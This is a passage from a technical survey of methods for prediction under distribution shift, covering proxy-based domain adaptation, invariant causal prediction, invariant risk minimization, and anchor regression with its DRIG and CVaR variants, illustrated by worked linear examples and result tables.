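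To adjust for the new group shares, the forecaster multiplies each group's probability given X by the ratio of the group's new share to its old one, and rescales the results to add up to one. The forecaster then averages the groups' forecasts using these weights. Suppose a group made up 10% of the training patients and makes up 90% of the new ones. Given a patient's records, the probability that they belong to the group is 20% under the old shares. The chance of disease is 90% inside the group and 10% outside. The original forecast is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26%. The new shares raise the probability of membership to about 95% and the forecast to about 86%.

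The harder part is learning about groups that nobody recorded. Among patients with the same concept value, X and W are related only through the group. The method tabulates X against W for these patients, then makes a second table of only those with a given outcome, which weights each group by its chance of that outcome. An eigendecomposition that compares the two tables uses the differences in these chances to separate the groups, and gives the distribution of W in each. Linear equations then give the other quantities, including the groups' new shares, which come from how often each value of X occurs in the old and new data. The method recovers the groups in an arbitrary order, but this doesn't affect the forecast.

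The team simulated two groups with the same change in shares, from 10% to 90%, and a noisy proxy. They scored models by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Model | AUROC in the new environment |
|---|---|
| Trained on the source, no adaptation | 0.686 |
| Reweighted to match the new covariates | 0.327 |
| Adapted with concepts and proxies | 0.813 |
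| Adapted with the true groups known | 0.917 |
| Trained on outcomes from the new environment | 0.919 |

The adapted model was a neural network that approximated the theoretical method. It closed a little over half of the gap, and nearly all of the rest was due to not knowing the groups. A more direct version of the eigendecomposition did worse than no adaptation when the proxy was this noisy. The simulation was designed to satisfy the assumptions about C and W, which usually can't be tested on real data because the groups are unobserved.

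### Bridge functions

The method in *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation* (Tsai, Pfohl and colleagues, 2024) avoids recovering the confounder, but it needs the proxy in the new environment too. It also needs either concepts in both the source and new environments or labelled data from several source environments. Individual predictions still require only X.

The method uses a bridge function, a function of the proxy and the covariates whose average, given X, equals the average outcome given X in every environment. In the linear example, with W = H plus noise, the bridge function is X + 2W. The analyst can learn and apply it in three steps:

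1. Predict W from X separately in each source environment. With A = a, the prediction is (X + a)/2.
2. Regress Y on X and this prediction, across the environments. The coefficients are 1 and 2, which give the bridge function.
3. Predict W from X again in the new environment, and put the result into the bridge function. After a shift h in H, the prediction of W is (X + h)/2, so the forecast is 2X + h.

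The risk is 3 for any h. In this example it stays at 3 if X also shifts, because the third step picks up that change. Without concepts, a single source environment would not be enough, because the predicted W would be proportional to X and the second step could not separate them.

Two environments suffice here because everything is linear. For a confounder with a finite number of categories, Tsai and colleagues show that there must be at least as many source environments, and at least as many proxy categories, as confounder categories, and that further conditions must also hold. For a continuous confounder and unrestricted functions, they give an example in which a function fits every source environment, however many there are, and still fails in the next one.

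In a simulated task with three source environments, their method had an AUROC of 0.885, compared with 0.803 for a model trained on the pooled sources and 0.943 for one trained on the new environment. In another task, the AUROC rose only from 0.848 to 0.857.

They also tried the method on chest X-rays. They resampled the data so that 10% of women and 90% of men had no abnormal finding in training, and then changed these proportions. Age served as the proxy and the radiology reports as concepts. With the reports, adaptation recovered much of the performance of a model trained on the new data. Without the reports, but with two source environments in which 10% and 20% of women had no abnormal finding, adaptation did no better than comparable methods that used only the source data. The team suspects the environments were too few or too similar. This problem seems likely to be common, since an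 analyst can't choose how much hospitals differ.

### When the proxy is too coarse

A proxy may not distinguish some values of the confounder. *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies* (Rahiminasab, Soumi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an expert who inspects drones from several manufacturers and gives the same grade to different levels of quality. The earlier theory requires the proxy to distinguish every level.

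One method groups all the values of H that produce the same distribution of the proxy. The proxy's distribution in each environment is a weighted mixture over these groups. If the source environments mix the groups in sufficiently different ways, the analyst can still learn the right predictor for a new environment. This requires labelled data with proxies from the sources, and covariates, sometimes with proxies, from the new environment. Because expert assessments are expensive, the method also chooses which cases experts should assess. Its reported squared errors are lower than those of earlier methods on simulated data and on adapted image, infant-health and census data.

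The result also requires that any differences in H that affect the outcome show up as differences between groups. If the expert gives two kinds of drone the same grade but one flies much further, a new manufacturer could make more of that kind without changing any grade, and no adjustment based on the grades would account for this.

A forecaster may also need to know what happens when someone sets X. *Transferring Causal Effects using Proxies* (2025) addresses this question for a new environment. In the linear example, if someone sets X at random after H has shifted by h, the average outcome is X + 2h instead of 2X + h. The average of the proxy gives h, so the analyst can calculate both averages.

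All of these methods assume that the proxy keeps measuring the same thing in the same way. *Conformal Prediction with Stable Measurement Mechanisms* (2026) makes a similar assumption for prediction intervals, though its proxy is a noisy reading of the outcome itself. Conformal prediction sets an interval's width from errors on held-out cases, so the interval can cover too few outcomes when the population changes. The analyst can correct for a change in how common the outcomes are if the distribution of readings for a given outcome and context stays the same. An ageing or recalibrated sensor would break that assumption.

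## Does a search for invariant predictors still find causes when its assumptions fail?

An analyst who doesn't know the causes of an outcome can look for sets of covariates that predict it in the same way in every environment. When the assumptions behind this search fail, it usually finds too few causes or none. If there is a hidden confounder, it can also return variables that are not direct causes. If the test misses a violation, the search can return an effect of the outcome.

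### Testing every set of covariates

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, introduced the standard method, invariant causal prediction. It has three steps:

1. For every set of covariates, including the empty one, test whether the set predicts the outcome in the same way in all environments. In a linear model, this means that the coefficients and the distribution of the errors stay the same, and that the errors are independent of the covariates in the set.
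2. Accept every set that the test does not reject at a chosen level, such as 5%.
3. Return only the covariates that belong to all the accepted sets.

The parents form an invariant set, so a valid 5% test accepts that set with at least 95% probability. When it does, the output, which is the overlap of all accepted sets, can contain only parents. The output is therefore a subset of the parents with at least 95% probability, however many sets the analyst tests.

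The earlier model with one cause and one effect, Y = X₁ + ε and X₂ = Y + ε₂, shows how this works. Suppose X₁, ε and ε₂ each have variance 1 in the first environment, and the variances of X₁ and ε₂ rise to 4 in the second.

| Covariates used | Coefficients, first environment | Coefficients, second environment | Risk, first | Risk, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 2 | 5 |
| X₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
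| X₂ | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 2.22 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Only X₁ passes, so the method returns the true parent.

Peters and colleagues simulated 100 kinds of random linear system, with 1,000 data sets each. Their method returned a false parent in at most about 5% of cases, while each of the six alternatives had an error rate of 40% or more in some systems. This caution made their method less successful at recovering the exact set of parents. It was the best at this in 23 of the 100 systems, compared with 54 for a method that exploits non-normal noise.

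### When the environments are too similar

As García Meixide and Ríos Insua point out, the power of the method depends heavily on how the environments differ. In the same small model, a search with unlimited data gives these results:

| What differs between environments | Accepted sets | Output |
|---|---|---|
| The variances of X₁ and ε₂ | {X₁} | X₁ |
| The variance of X₁ only | {X₁} and {X₁, X₂} | X₁ |
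| The variance of ε₂ only | {} and {X₁} | Nothing |
| Nothing (with normal noise) | All four | Nothing |

If the search returns no predictors, a forecaster who relies on it always predicts the average. This forecast ignores the parent X₁, so shifting X₁ by v raises the risk to 2 + v², while the forecast from X₁ would keep a risk of 1.

Peters and colleagues proved that the method can find all the parents of a normally distributed outcome if, for each covariate, some environment disturbs that covariate alone. Even then, it can miss parents if the disturbances don't change the outcome's distribution. In one of their examples, Y = X₁ + X₂ + ε and X₂ = −X₁ + ε₂, where X₁ and ε₂ have the same distribution. One environment is undisturbed, another fixes X₁ at zero, and a third fixes X₂ at zero. The outcome is ε₂ + ε in the first two and X₁ + ε in the third, so its distribution is the same in all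 three. The empty set therefore passes the invariance test, and the output omits both parents.

Real environments may differ only a little. The same team studied which of 4,739 American pupils earned a bachelor's degree, and split them into two environments by distance to the nearest four-year college. The test accepted 1,565 of the 8,192 possible sets of covariates. The confidence interval excluded zero for only two variables, the pupil's test score and whether the father lacked a college degree.

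The search can return the empty set even when the empty set is not invariant. Suppose X₁ influences X₂, X₂ influences Y, and the environments disturb only X₁. Either covariate is enough to account for the disturbance, so {X₁}, {X₂} and {X₁, X₂} all pass the invariance test, and only the empty set fails. The output is still empty because no covariate belongs to all three passing sets.

### When a confounder is hidden

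Now add a hidden confounder H to that chain:

X₂ = X₁ + H + ε₂  
Y = X₂ + H + ε

X₁, H and the two noise terms are independent. Each has variance 1, except that X₁ has variance 4 in the second environment. The only parent of Y is X₂.

| Covariates used | Best forecast, first environment | Best forecast, second environment | Risk, first | Risk, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 7 | 10 |
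| X₁ | X₁ | X₁ | 6 | 6 |
| X₂ | 1.33X₂ | 1.17X₂ | 1.67 | 1.83 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 1.5X₂ − 0.5X₁ | 1.5X₂ − 0.5X₁ | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The test rejects {X₂}, the true parent, because X₂ is less informative about H when X₁ varies more. It accepts {X₁} and {X₁, X₂}, so the output is X₁, the only variable in both sets. X₁ is an ancestor of the outcome (an indirect cause) but not a parent. If X₂ shifts by v, a predictor using only X₁ has risk 6 + v², while the causal forecast, X₂ itself, has a constant risk of 2.

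Peters and colleagues proved that, with a perfect test, the output still contains only ancestors of the outcome under two assumptions. The first is that the environment can be treated as a variable with an arrow to everything it disturbs. The second is faithfulness, which means that every independence in the data comes from the graph and not from effects that happen to cancel. If an invariant set contains non-ancestors, at least one of them influences no other member of the set, and removing it leaves the set invariant. Repeating this leaves an invariant set of ancestors, so no non-ancestor can belong to every invariant set.

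The original guarantee still holds when the outcome has hidden causes, as long as those causes are unrelated to the measured parents and unaffected by the environment. *Causal invariance in graphical models with latent variables* (2026) describes graphs with hidden variables in which the measured parents remain an invariant set, and gives a test for normally distributed outcomes.

Peters and colleagues also suggest a weaker test for confounded data. A set of covariates passes if some coefficients b give Y − bᵀX the same distribution in every environment, even if this error depends on the covariates. In the example, X₂ now passes with its causal coefficient of 1. But X₁ also passes with a coefficient of 1, so the accepted sets have no covariate in common. The method therefore returns no false causes, but it still omits the parent. If the environments also disturb X₂ separately, X₁ fails the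 weaker test and the method finds X₂, whereas the original test rejects every set. The weaker test takes a lot of computation, because ordinary regression no longer gives the right coefficients to try.

### When the test rejects the true parents

If the environments act directly on the outcome, under faithfulness no set is invariant. With enough data, the test rejects every set and the method returns nothing. A linear test can also reject the parents when the mechanism has not changed. Suppose Y = X₁² + ε, where X₁ is normal with variance 1. If the mean of X₁ rises from 0 to 1, the best linear slope rises from 0 to 2.

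An empty output is a safe failure in the sense that it contains no false causes. But the test has to reject the wrong sets as well as the right one, and in small samples it may not. Return to the model with one cause and one effect, and suppose the second environment simply adds 0.5 to the outcome's equation. With 100 cases in each environment, a test that compares average errors has roughly these expected values, where a 5% test rejects above about 2:

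| Covariates used | Expected test statistic |
|---|---|
| X₁ (the parent) | 3.5 |
| None | 2.5 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 2.5 |
| X₂ (the effect) | 1.4 |

The set containing only the true parent is the most likely to fail the invariance test. The set containing only the effect is the most likely to pass, because the effect moves with the outcome and so hides two-thirds of the change. If no other set passes, the method returns a descendant of the outcome. The theorem about ancestors doesn't rule this out, since it assumes a perfect test.

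If only a few environments act on the outcome, Peters and colleagues suggest accepting a set that is invariant across all but a set number of environments. In their study of yeast genes, they also made predictions only when at least one set fitted well, with a p-value above 0.1. Their data covered 160 normal samples and 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene, and they checked each claimed cause against the strain that lacked it. Six of the eight claims they could check were correct, counting indirect causes, compared with 9.2% for random guesses. When they lowered the p-value threshold to 0.01, nine of 21 were correct. This suggests that the safeguard was useful, but it would often fail in the example above, where a statistic of 1.4 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.15, which is above the 0.1 threshold.

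### Choosing an invariant set for its predictions

The overlap of the accepted sets is meant to support causal claims, and it can be a poor basis for forecasts. In the confounded example, the overlap is X₁, and predicting from it gives a risk of 6. Predicting from the accepted set {X₁, X₂} gives a risk of 1.5, which is just as stable when X₁ shifts.

Javidian, Pandey and Jamshidi (2021), in *Scalable Causal Domain Adaptation*, look for the invariant set that predicts best. They first find the outcome's Markov blanket, a set of variables that makes all others uninformative about the outcome once it is known. If the blanket does not include the environment variable, they use all of it. Otherwise they test every subset of the blanket for invariance and choose the invariant one with the smallest error in the training data. A blanket of ten variables has only 1,024 subsets, however many covariates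 the analyst recorded. They prove that standard algorithms still find the blanket when there are hidden confounders, given faithfulness and enough data.

In the confounded example, this method uses both covariates, so its risk is 1.5. But its coefficients are not the causal ones, and a shift of v in X₂, which the training environments never disturbed, adds 0.25v² to the risk. If the environment acts on the outcome itself, the method finds no suitable set of covariates and makes no prediction.

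Javidian and colleagues illustrate the gain by predicting diabetes in patients aged 50 or over from data on younger ones. Predictions from all four symptoms they considered had a squared error of 0.29, while predictions from only the two that were invariant under their assumed graph had an error of 0.221.

### From sets to equal risks

With 25 covariates, there are more than 33 million sets to test. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025) proves that deciding whether a large invariant set exists is NP-hard under a definition of invariance based on covariances. So unless P = NP, no algorithm can decide this quickly in every case.

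Invariant risk minimization, which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, was an influential attempt to avoid the search. It learns a transformation of the covariates so that the same predictor is best in every environment. The approach is attractive for images, where no single pixel is a cause. A classifier might learn to recognise a cow by its shape instead of the grass behind it. In 2021, papers by Elan Rosenfeld and colleagues and by Pritish Kamath and colleagues gave examples in which the method fails to find the invariant predictor. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Invariance Learning via Efficient Optimization of a Nonconvex Objective*, describe the method's empirical success as partly debated.

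Wang and colleagues' method for linear models looks for coefficients that give the same risk in every environment. It minimises the largest risk plus a penalty on the gap between the largest and the average risk. This objective is not convex, so a gradient method could stop at a poor solution. But they prove that, under their conditions and with a strong penalty, every point where it can stop is close to β.

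The method allows hidden confounding, provided that the environments only add disturbances to the covariates and that these are uncorrelated with the noise. This can work because the confounding term in the earlier risk formula is the same in every environment. If two environments have shifts with second moments M₁ and M₂, the risk of b therefore differs between them by

(β − b)ᵀ(M₁ − M₂)(β − b).

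If M₁ exceeds M₂ in every direction, the difference is zero only when b = β, so two environments can be enough for any number of covariates. Wang and colleagues extend the condition to groups of environments, where a weighted average of the shifts in one group must exceed a weighted average of the shifts in another.

If the disturbances are too limited, other predictors also have equal risks across environments. In the confounded example, where only X₁ varies, this is true of every forecast of the form kX₁ + (1 − k)X₂. The method picks the one with the lowest risk, which is again 1.5X₂ − 0.5X₁.

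The method can also fail when the environments disturb every covariate. Wang and colleagues consider three covariates and three environments, each of which disturbs a different covariate by the same amount. If the covariates don't influence each other, any predictor whose three coefficient errors have the same size has the same risk in all three environments. Suppose each disturbance has variance 1, and each covariate's own noise has variance 1 and a covariance of 0.3 with the outcome's noise ξ. The method then makes all three coefficients too large by 0.225, so a covariate with no effect on the outcome gets a coefficient of 0.225. Adding one undisturbed environment would solve the problem.

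### Making environments from a single data set

*Causal generalized linear models via Pearson risk invariance* (Polinelli, Vinciotti and Wit, 2024) argues that sufficiently different environments are rarely available. For some types of outcome, it looks for the parents in a single environment. If the outcome is a count that follows a Poisson distribution given its parents, its variance equals its mean. The average of the squared error divided by the predicted variance, called the Pearson risk, is then exactly 1 for the true model. A hidden cause would generally make the counts more variable than this, so the measured parents would fail the check. The method also covers yes-or-no outcomes, but there any set of covariates has a Pearson risk of 1 if the model gives the correct probabilities for that set. For these outcomes, the method can identify the parents only if the model fits the other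 sets badly.

Yang and colleagues instead create synthetic environments by reweighting one data set. If the outcome is a causal function of the covariates plus noise that is independent of the function's value, the function's average squared error is the same for high and low predictions. Giving more weight to either group therefore doesn't change the function's risk. The method penalises any predictor whose error varies with its predictions. It measures this variation by comparing the error among cases with predictions below each possible threshold with the error over all cases.

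As the penalty grows, the method approaches the predictor with the lowest risk among those whose average squared error is the same whatever value they predict. The target is the same when the assumed model is wrong, and several predictors may tie for the lowest risk. The target is the causal function if no predictor with this constant average error is correlated with the noise in the outcome.

That condition fails whenever the covariates and the outcome are jointly normal and least squares differs from the causal function. In the model with one cause and one effect, the error of the least-squares forecast 0.5X₁ + 0.5X₂ is independent of both covariates, so its penalty is zero. Its risk is also lower than that of the causal forecast, so the method chooses it however strong the penalty, and the resulting predictor includes the effect. Hidden confounding can cause the same problem. Yang and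 colleagues provide a test of whether the error is constant, but it can't distinguish between two predictors that both satisfy this condition.

The comparison with anchor regression and DRIG, a method by Shen and colleagues that penalises extra risk in disturbed environments, used non-normal noise. The outcome had one cause, with a coefficient of 2, and one effect. A recorded anchor disturbed the effect weakly, accounting for about 1.4% of its variance. In the test data, either the relation between the outcome and its effect was reversed or the noise in the effect was tripled.

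| Method | Worst-case risk | Distance of coefficients from β |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 13.85 | 0.856 |
| DRIG | 12.68 | 0.802 |
| Anchor regression | 6.56 | 0.370 |
| Synthetic environments, anchor ignored | 4.22 | 0.053 |
| Synthetic environments within each anchor value | 4.11 | 0.035 |
| Causal function | 4.01 | 0 |

The synthetic environments came close to the causal function even without the anchor, because the shape of the noise provided information that the weak anchor could not. But the design favours them. With unlimited data and a strong enough penalty, anchor regression would also drop the effect, since any weight on it makes the forecast error depend on the anchor.

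The team also chose each method's settings by their performance on the test shifts, which a forecaster could not do. This matters for the new method because it has no rule yet for choosing the penalty from the data. In a nonlinear simulation, its distance from the causal function fell from 0.70 without a penalty to 0.41 with a moderate one, then rose to 0.80 with the strongest.

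## How does anchor regression protect against shifts of limited size?

Anchor regression looks for the linear predictor with the smallest worst-case risk over shifts that resemble those in the training data but may be larger, up to a limit the analyst sets. It requires an anchor, a measured variable that nothing else in the system influences and that creates variation in the training data. For a supplier with data from several kiosks, the anchor could be each kiosk's town. Rothenhäusler and colleagues advise choosing an anchor that matches the change the analyst fears, such as location if the predictor must work in new places.

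### The objective

For any coefficients b, a linear regression on the anchor splits the forecast error Y − bᵀX into a part that the anchor explains and a part that it does not. Anchor regression chooses the b that minimises

**E[(unexplained part)²] + γ E[(explained part)²].**

If the anchor is a town label, the explained part is the average error in each town. A γ above 1 therefore penalises a predictor that is too high on average in some towns and too low in others.

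With γ = 1, the two parts count equally, which gives ordinary least squares. With γ = 0, only the variation within towns counts, which is the same as removing the anchor's effect from every variable before fitting. As γ goes to infinity, the solution approaches two-stage least squares, the standard instrumental-variable estimator. For finite samples, the estimators in this family are the same as the K-class estimators that economists introduced in the 1950s.

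The computation is ordinary least squares on transformed data. The analyst multiplies both the covariates and the outcomes by

I + (√γ − 1)Π_A,

where Π_A = A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ is the matrix that projects onto the anchor data. This multiplies the explained part of each variable by √γ and leaves the rest alone. Suppose γ = 4, and a day is 5 degrees warmer than the overall average in a town that is 2 degrees warmer than average. The transformation doubles the town's 2 degrees and keeps the day's own 3, which gives 7. The fit thus uses data in which the towns differ more than they really do. The usual p-values are not valid for such data.

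### The theorem and its proof

The model collects the covariates, the outcome and any hidden variables H in one vector:

(X, Y, H) = B(X, Y, H) + ε + MA.

B holds the effects of these variables on each other, and ε is noise that is independent of the anchor and averages zero. M, which stood for a bound on the shift in an earlier formula, is here the matrix of the anchor's effects. In a new environment, a shift v replaces MA. Rothenhäusler and colleagues proved that for every b, the objective equals the worst-case risk over all shifts with

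**vvᵀ ⪯ γ M E[AAᵀ] Mᵀ.**

The symbol ⪯ means that the right side is at least as large in every direction. In each direction, v can therefore be up to √γ times the root-mean-square shift in the training data.

The proof has four steps:

1. Solving the model gives (X, Y, H) = (I − B)⁻¹(ε + MA). The forecast error is a weighted sum of these variables, so it equals wᵀ(ε + MA) for some vector w that depends on b.
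2. In the training data, the anchor explains wᵀMA and leaves wᵀε. The objective is therefore E[(wᵀε)²] + γE[(wᵀMA)²].
3. In the new environment, the error is wᵀ(ε + v). Its average square is E[(wᵀε)²] + (wᵀv)², because the noise averages zero.
4. The bound on v keeps (wᵀv)² at or below γwᵀM E[AAᵀ]Mᵀw, which is γE[(wᵀMA)²]. One of the allowed shifts reaches this limit, so the worst-case risk equals the objective.

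Ordinary least squares is anchor regression with γ = 1, so by the same theorem it has the smallest worst-case risk over shifts no larger than those in training.

*CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts* (Londschien, 2026) shows that the noise need only be uncorrelated with the anchor. The noise variance can therefore differ between training environments, but the risk guarantee applies to noise that follows the average training distribution.

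### No instrument, no list of causes

The proof doesn't depend on which entries of M are zero, so an anchor, unlike an instrument, may act directly on the outcome or on a hidden confounder. The analyst doesn't have to know which covariates are parents or descendants, and the equations may contain feedback loops. Rothenhäusler and colleagues count 512 possible graphs that the model covers when there is one covariate, one anchor and one confounder.

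The price is that the coefficients no longer identify causes. In the earlier example where the anchor moved the hidden confounder, the causal coefficient was 1, but anchor regression approaches 3 as γ grows. It can even give more weight to an effect of the outcome. Suppose the anchor acts on the outcome itself, and the only covariate is an effect:

Y = A + ε  
X = Y + ε_X

If A and both noise terms have variance 1, the coefficient on X is (1 + γ)/(2 + γ), which rises from 0.5 at γ = 0 to 0.86 at γ = 5 and approaches 1 as γ grows. The causal coefficient is 0, and its risk is 1 + v² when the outcome shifts by v. A coefficient of 1 keeps the risk at 1 under the same shift, because X moves with the outcome. That coefficient would fail if someone disturbed X directly, since this anchor created no variation of that kind.

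If the anchor shifts the outcome but none of the covariates, the part of the residual that the anchor explains is the same for every b. Changing γ then has no effect on the choice of b, and no predictor based on those covariates can protect against the shift.

### The confounded model along γ

In the earlier model with a hidden confounder, A moves X up or down by 1, H affects both X and Y, and the causal coefficient is 1. The forecast error is

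Y − bX = (1 − b)A + (3 − b)H + (1 − b)ε_X + ε_Y,

so the objective is (3 − b)² + (1 − b)² + 1 + γ(1 − b)². The minimum is at b = 1 + 2/(2 + γ).

| γ | Coefficient | Risk when X shifts by t | Risk at t² = 5 | Beats the causal coefficient up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 + t² | 8 | t = 1.4 |
| 1 (least squares) | 1.67 | 3.22 + 0.44t² | 5.44 | t = 2 |
| 5 | 1.29 | 4.02 + 0.08t² | 4.43 | t = 3.5 |
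| ∞ (causal) | 1 | 5 | 5 | – |

For shifts of up to √5, or about 2.24, the coefficient 1.29 has the lowest worst-case risk. Its risk is 0.8 higher than that of least squares when there is no shift, but lower once the shift exceeds about 1.5. The anchor regression coefficient has lower risk than the causal coefficient until the shift reaches √(2γ + 2), which is always larger than the √γ that the analyst planned for.

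Overestimating the shift somewhat raises the risk only slightly here. If X shifts by 1.8, the ideal γ is 1.8², or 3.24, and gives a risk of 4.24. With γ = 5 the risk is 4.28, compared with 4.66 for least squares.

### Choosing γ

If an analyst can say how many times larger future shifts might be than past ones, they can set γ to the square of that number. Alternatively, they can choose the share of environments to protect. In an environment with a given anchor value, the risk is the variance of the unexplained part plus the square of the average error there. If the covariates, outcome and anchor are jointly normal, the average error is normally distributed across environments, and its square follows a scaled chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. The objective therefore equals a quantile of the risk across environments. Setting γ = 3.84 minimises the 95th percentile, and least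 squares minimises roughly the 68th. This quantile result does not require a causal model.

Real data are rarely normal, so Rothenhäusler and colleagues recommend cross-validation instead. The analyst holds out whole environments and picks the γ that minimises a chosen quantile of the risk in them. This works only if future environments differ from each other in much the same way as past ones.

They tried this on 17,379 hourly counts of bicycle rentals in Washington, predicting the square root of the count from four weather variables, with the day as the anchor. The best γ was about 0.35 for the 5th percentile of the daily error and about 2 for the 90th, where the formula that assumes a normal distribution gives 2.7. At the 90th percentile, the error was 10% lower than with least squares. In practice, the gain would probably be smaller, because they picked the best γ on the same held-out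 data they used to measure the gain.

Londschien points out that small environments weaken the penalty, because sampling noise adds to every estimated average error. With ten cases in each environment, γ = 5 has the effect of about γ = 3.6, and no value of γ has an effective value above 10.

### When every γ gives the same answer

If the coefficients are the same at γ = 0 and in the limit of infinite γ, they are the same for every γ in between. Rothenhäusler and colleagues call this anchor stability. The confounded model is not anchor stable, because its coefficient falls from 2 to 1 as γ increases. Without the confounder, the coefficient would be 1 for every γ.

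Suppose the coefficients are anchor stable and there is some predictor whose error the anchor does not explain at all, a condition the analyst can test. Then the risk is constant under shifts of any size in the anchor's directions, and a new regression on the shifted data would give the same coefficients.

A causal reading also requires that the graph have no cycles, that some anchor act on each covariate, and that no effects happen to cancel. Under these conditions, anchor stability implies that the coefficients are the total causal effects of the covariates and that no hidden variable confounds them. This helps an analyst who doesn't know whether a variable is a valid instrument or a confounder. But with a weak anchor, the estimate for large γ is imprecise, so failing to find a difference between the two ends of the range of γ is poor evidence of stability.

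A study of gene activity in 13 human tissues used a weaker form of the same idea, ranking associations by their smallest coefficient between γ = 0 and γ = 1. The top associations in one tissue recurred in other tissues more often than those from a lasso. Predictions were much harder to transfer. The variance explained by a lasso averaged 37% within a tissue but was slightly negative in a different one.

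### Censored and ordered outcomes

Squared error does not suit an outcome such as survival time, which is unknown for patients still alive when a study ends. *Distributional Anchor Regression* (Kook, Sick and Bühlmann, 2021) replaces squared error with the negative log-likelihood of a model for the whole distribution of the outcome. The penalty then applies to score residuals, which measure how each observation's likelihood would change if its predicted distribution shifted slightly.

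In a linear model with normal noise, the score residual is the ordinary error divided by its standard deviation. It is also defined when the outcome is only partly known. For example, if a common type of survival model gives a patient a 50% chance of living past a certain day, the formulas of Kook and colleagues give a score residual of about 0.69 for a patient still alive when observation ends that day, and about −0.31 for one who dies then. A large penalty makes these residuals uncorrelated with the anchor, so the model is not systematically too optimistic in some hospitals and too pessimistic in others.

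This extends the method to more kinds of outcome, including ordered categories, but does not protect against new kinds of shift. The short proof above does not carry over, because it relies on squaring an error that is linear in the shift.

### Changes in variance

Anchor regression responds only to differences in averages. If an intervention makes the price more erratic without changing its average, a town label explains none of the extra variation, and the penalty ignores it. DRIG, the method by Shen and colleagues that appeared in the comparison with synthetic environments, uses this information too. It starts from a reference environment with the least variation and minimises

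(risk in the reference environment) + γ × (average extra risk across all environments).

If the environments differ only in their averages and the reference environment has no shift, the DRIG objective equals the anchor regression objective. Otherwise, DRIG protects against a larger set of disturbances than anchor regression does. Let S₀ be the second moment of the noise and shifts together in the reference environment, and let S̄ be the average of this second moment over all environments. DRIG protects against all disturbances whose second moment is at most S₀ + γ(S̄ − S₀), so γ enlarges changes in variance as well as in the mean.

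One of their examples has a causal coefficient of 2 and noise terms in X and Y with variance 1 and covariance 0.5. Half of the training data are undisturbed. In the other half, X has an added shift with mean 0.5 and variance 1. Averaged over both halves, the shift's second moment is 0.625, of which only 0.125 comes from the mean. With γ = 5, anchor regression enlarges only the latter part and protects against second moments up to 0.5 + 5 × 0.125 = 1.125. DRIG protects up to 5 × 0.625 = 3.125. From their equations, the risks at that limit are:

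| Predictor | Risk at a second moment of 3.125 |
|---|---|
| Least squares on all the data | 1.08 |
| Causal coefficient | 1.00 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 5 | 0.99 |
| DRIG, γ = 5 | 0.94 |

Anchor regression and DRIG differ in the directions of shift they protect against, and this can matter more than how they differ in the size of shift. With two environments, anchor regression can enlarge mean shifts in only one or two directions, however many covariates there are. DRIG can protect in every direction if the disturbed environment has extra variance in all of them.

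### Rare shifts

Averaging over environments can hide a large but rare shift. Londschien gives an example with two covariates that are correlated with the outcome only through hidden confounders. In 90% of the training data, the first covariate shifts by 1 in either direction. In the other 10%, the second shifts by 3. The average squared shift is 0.9 for each covariate, so the set of shifts that anchor regression protects against is a circle. To protect against the rare shift of 3, the analyst needs γ = 10, which also protects against shifts of 3 in the first covariate that never occurred.

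CVaR anchor regression replaces the average of the squared mean errors with their average over the worst fraction α of environments, known in finance as conditional value at risk (CVaR). If α is no larger than the share of the rarest environment, the protected set is the smallest convex region containing all the training shifts and their negatives, scaled by √γ. In the example, γ = 1 and α = 0.1 are enough to cover the rare shift. The risks below follow from Londschien's equations.

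| Method | Risk under the common shifts | Risk under the rare shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 3.22 | 3.17 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 4 | 3.45 | 2.70 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 10 | 3.68 | 2.74 |
| CVaR anchor regression, γ = 1, α = 0.1 | 3.45 | 2.45 |

Raising γ from 4 to 10 makes ordinary anchor regression worse under both kinds of shift, even though its formal guarantee covers the rare shift only at γ = 10. The CVaR version does better because it shrinks the second coefficient much more than the first.

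It also differs from DRIG by averaging the variance of the errors over all environments, so an environment does not get extra weight just because it is noisy. This is sensible if the noise is a nuisance, but DRIG seems the better choice if the analyst is worried about the extra variance itself.

When the shifts have an elliptical distribution, such as a normal one, the CVaR version is equivalent to ordinary anchor regression with a larger γ but gives more variable estimates. It has an advantage only when the shifts are unevenly distributed or the model is misspecified. Londschien also trained predictors of New York taxi fares on six million trips from July 2019 and tested them on trips from April 2020, during the pandemic. Among models with a similar average risk across pickup zones, those with smaller α and γ had a lower risk in the worst tenth of zones.

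### Any two environments

The method of Berarducci and colleagues, which assumes no causal model, removes the need for a reference environment. DRIG's basic theorem requires one environment to vary least in every direction. Here, one environment may vary more in temperature and the other more in price, because the penalty uses the absolute size of each difference. The worst-case risk is

(average risk in the two environments) + (γ/2)(b − β*)ᵀG(b − β*),

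where G measures how much the covariates' second moments differ between the environments, and β* is the predictor at which the difference in risk is stationary. In this method, γ = 0 gives least squares on the pooled data, and a large γ moves the coefficients towards β*.

In one simulation, X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂. One environment disturbs X₁ and the other disturbs X₂. As γ grows, the coefficients on X₁ and X₂ approach their causal values of 1 and 0. The coefficients from anchor regression with the environment label as its anchor do not, because the method can only require the average errors in the two environments to be equal. This gives one equation, which isn't enough to determine two coefficients.

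The protected set includes nonlinear systems and changes to the outcome's own equation, as long as the second moments stay within the bound. But the analyst can no longer tell from the kind of intervention whether a new environment is in the set. The bound may also allow distributions that the real system could not produce, and protecting against those can make predictions less accurate on the distributions it could.

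The team tested the method on single human cells, predicting the activity of one gene from nine others. The training data were 11,485 undisturbed cells and 1,120 cells in which experimenters had disturbed one of four predictor genes. Least squares had the lower error in about 75% of 417 new environments, each with a different disturbed gene. When they trained on only 100 cells from each environment, least squares had the lower error in 23%.

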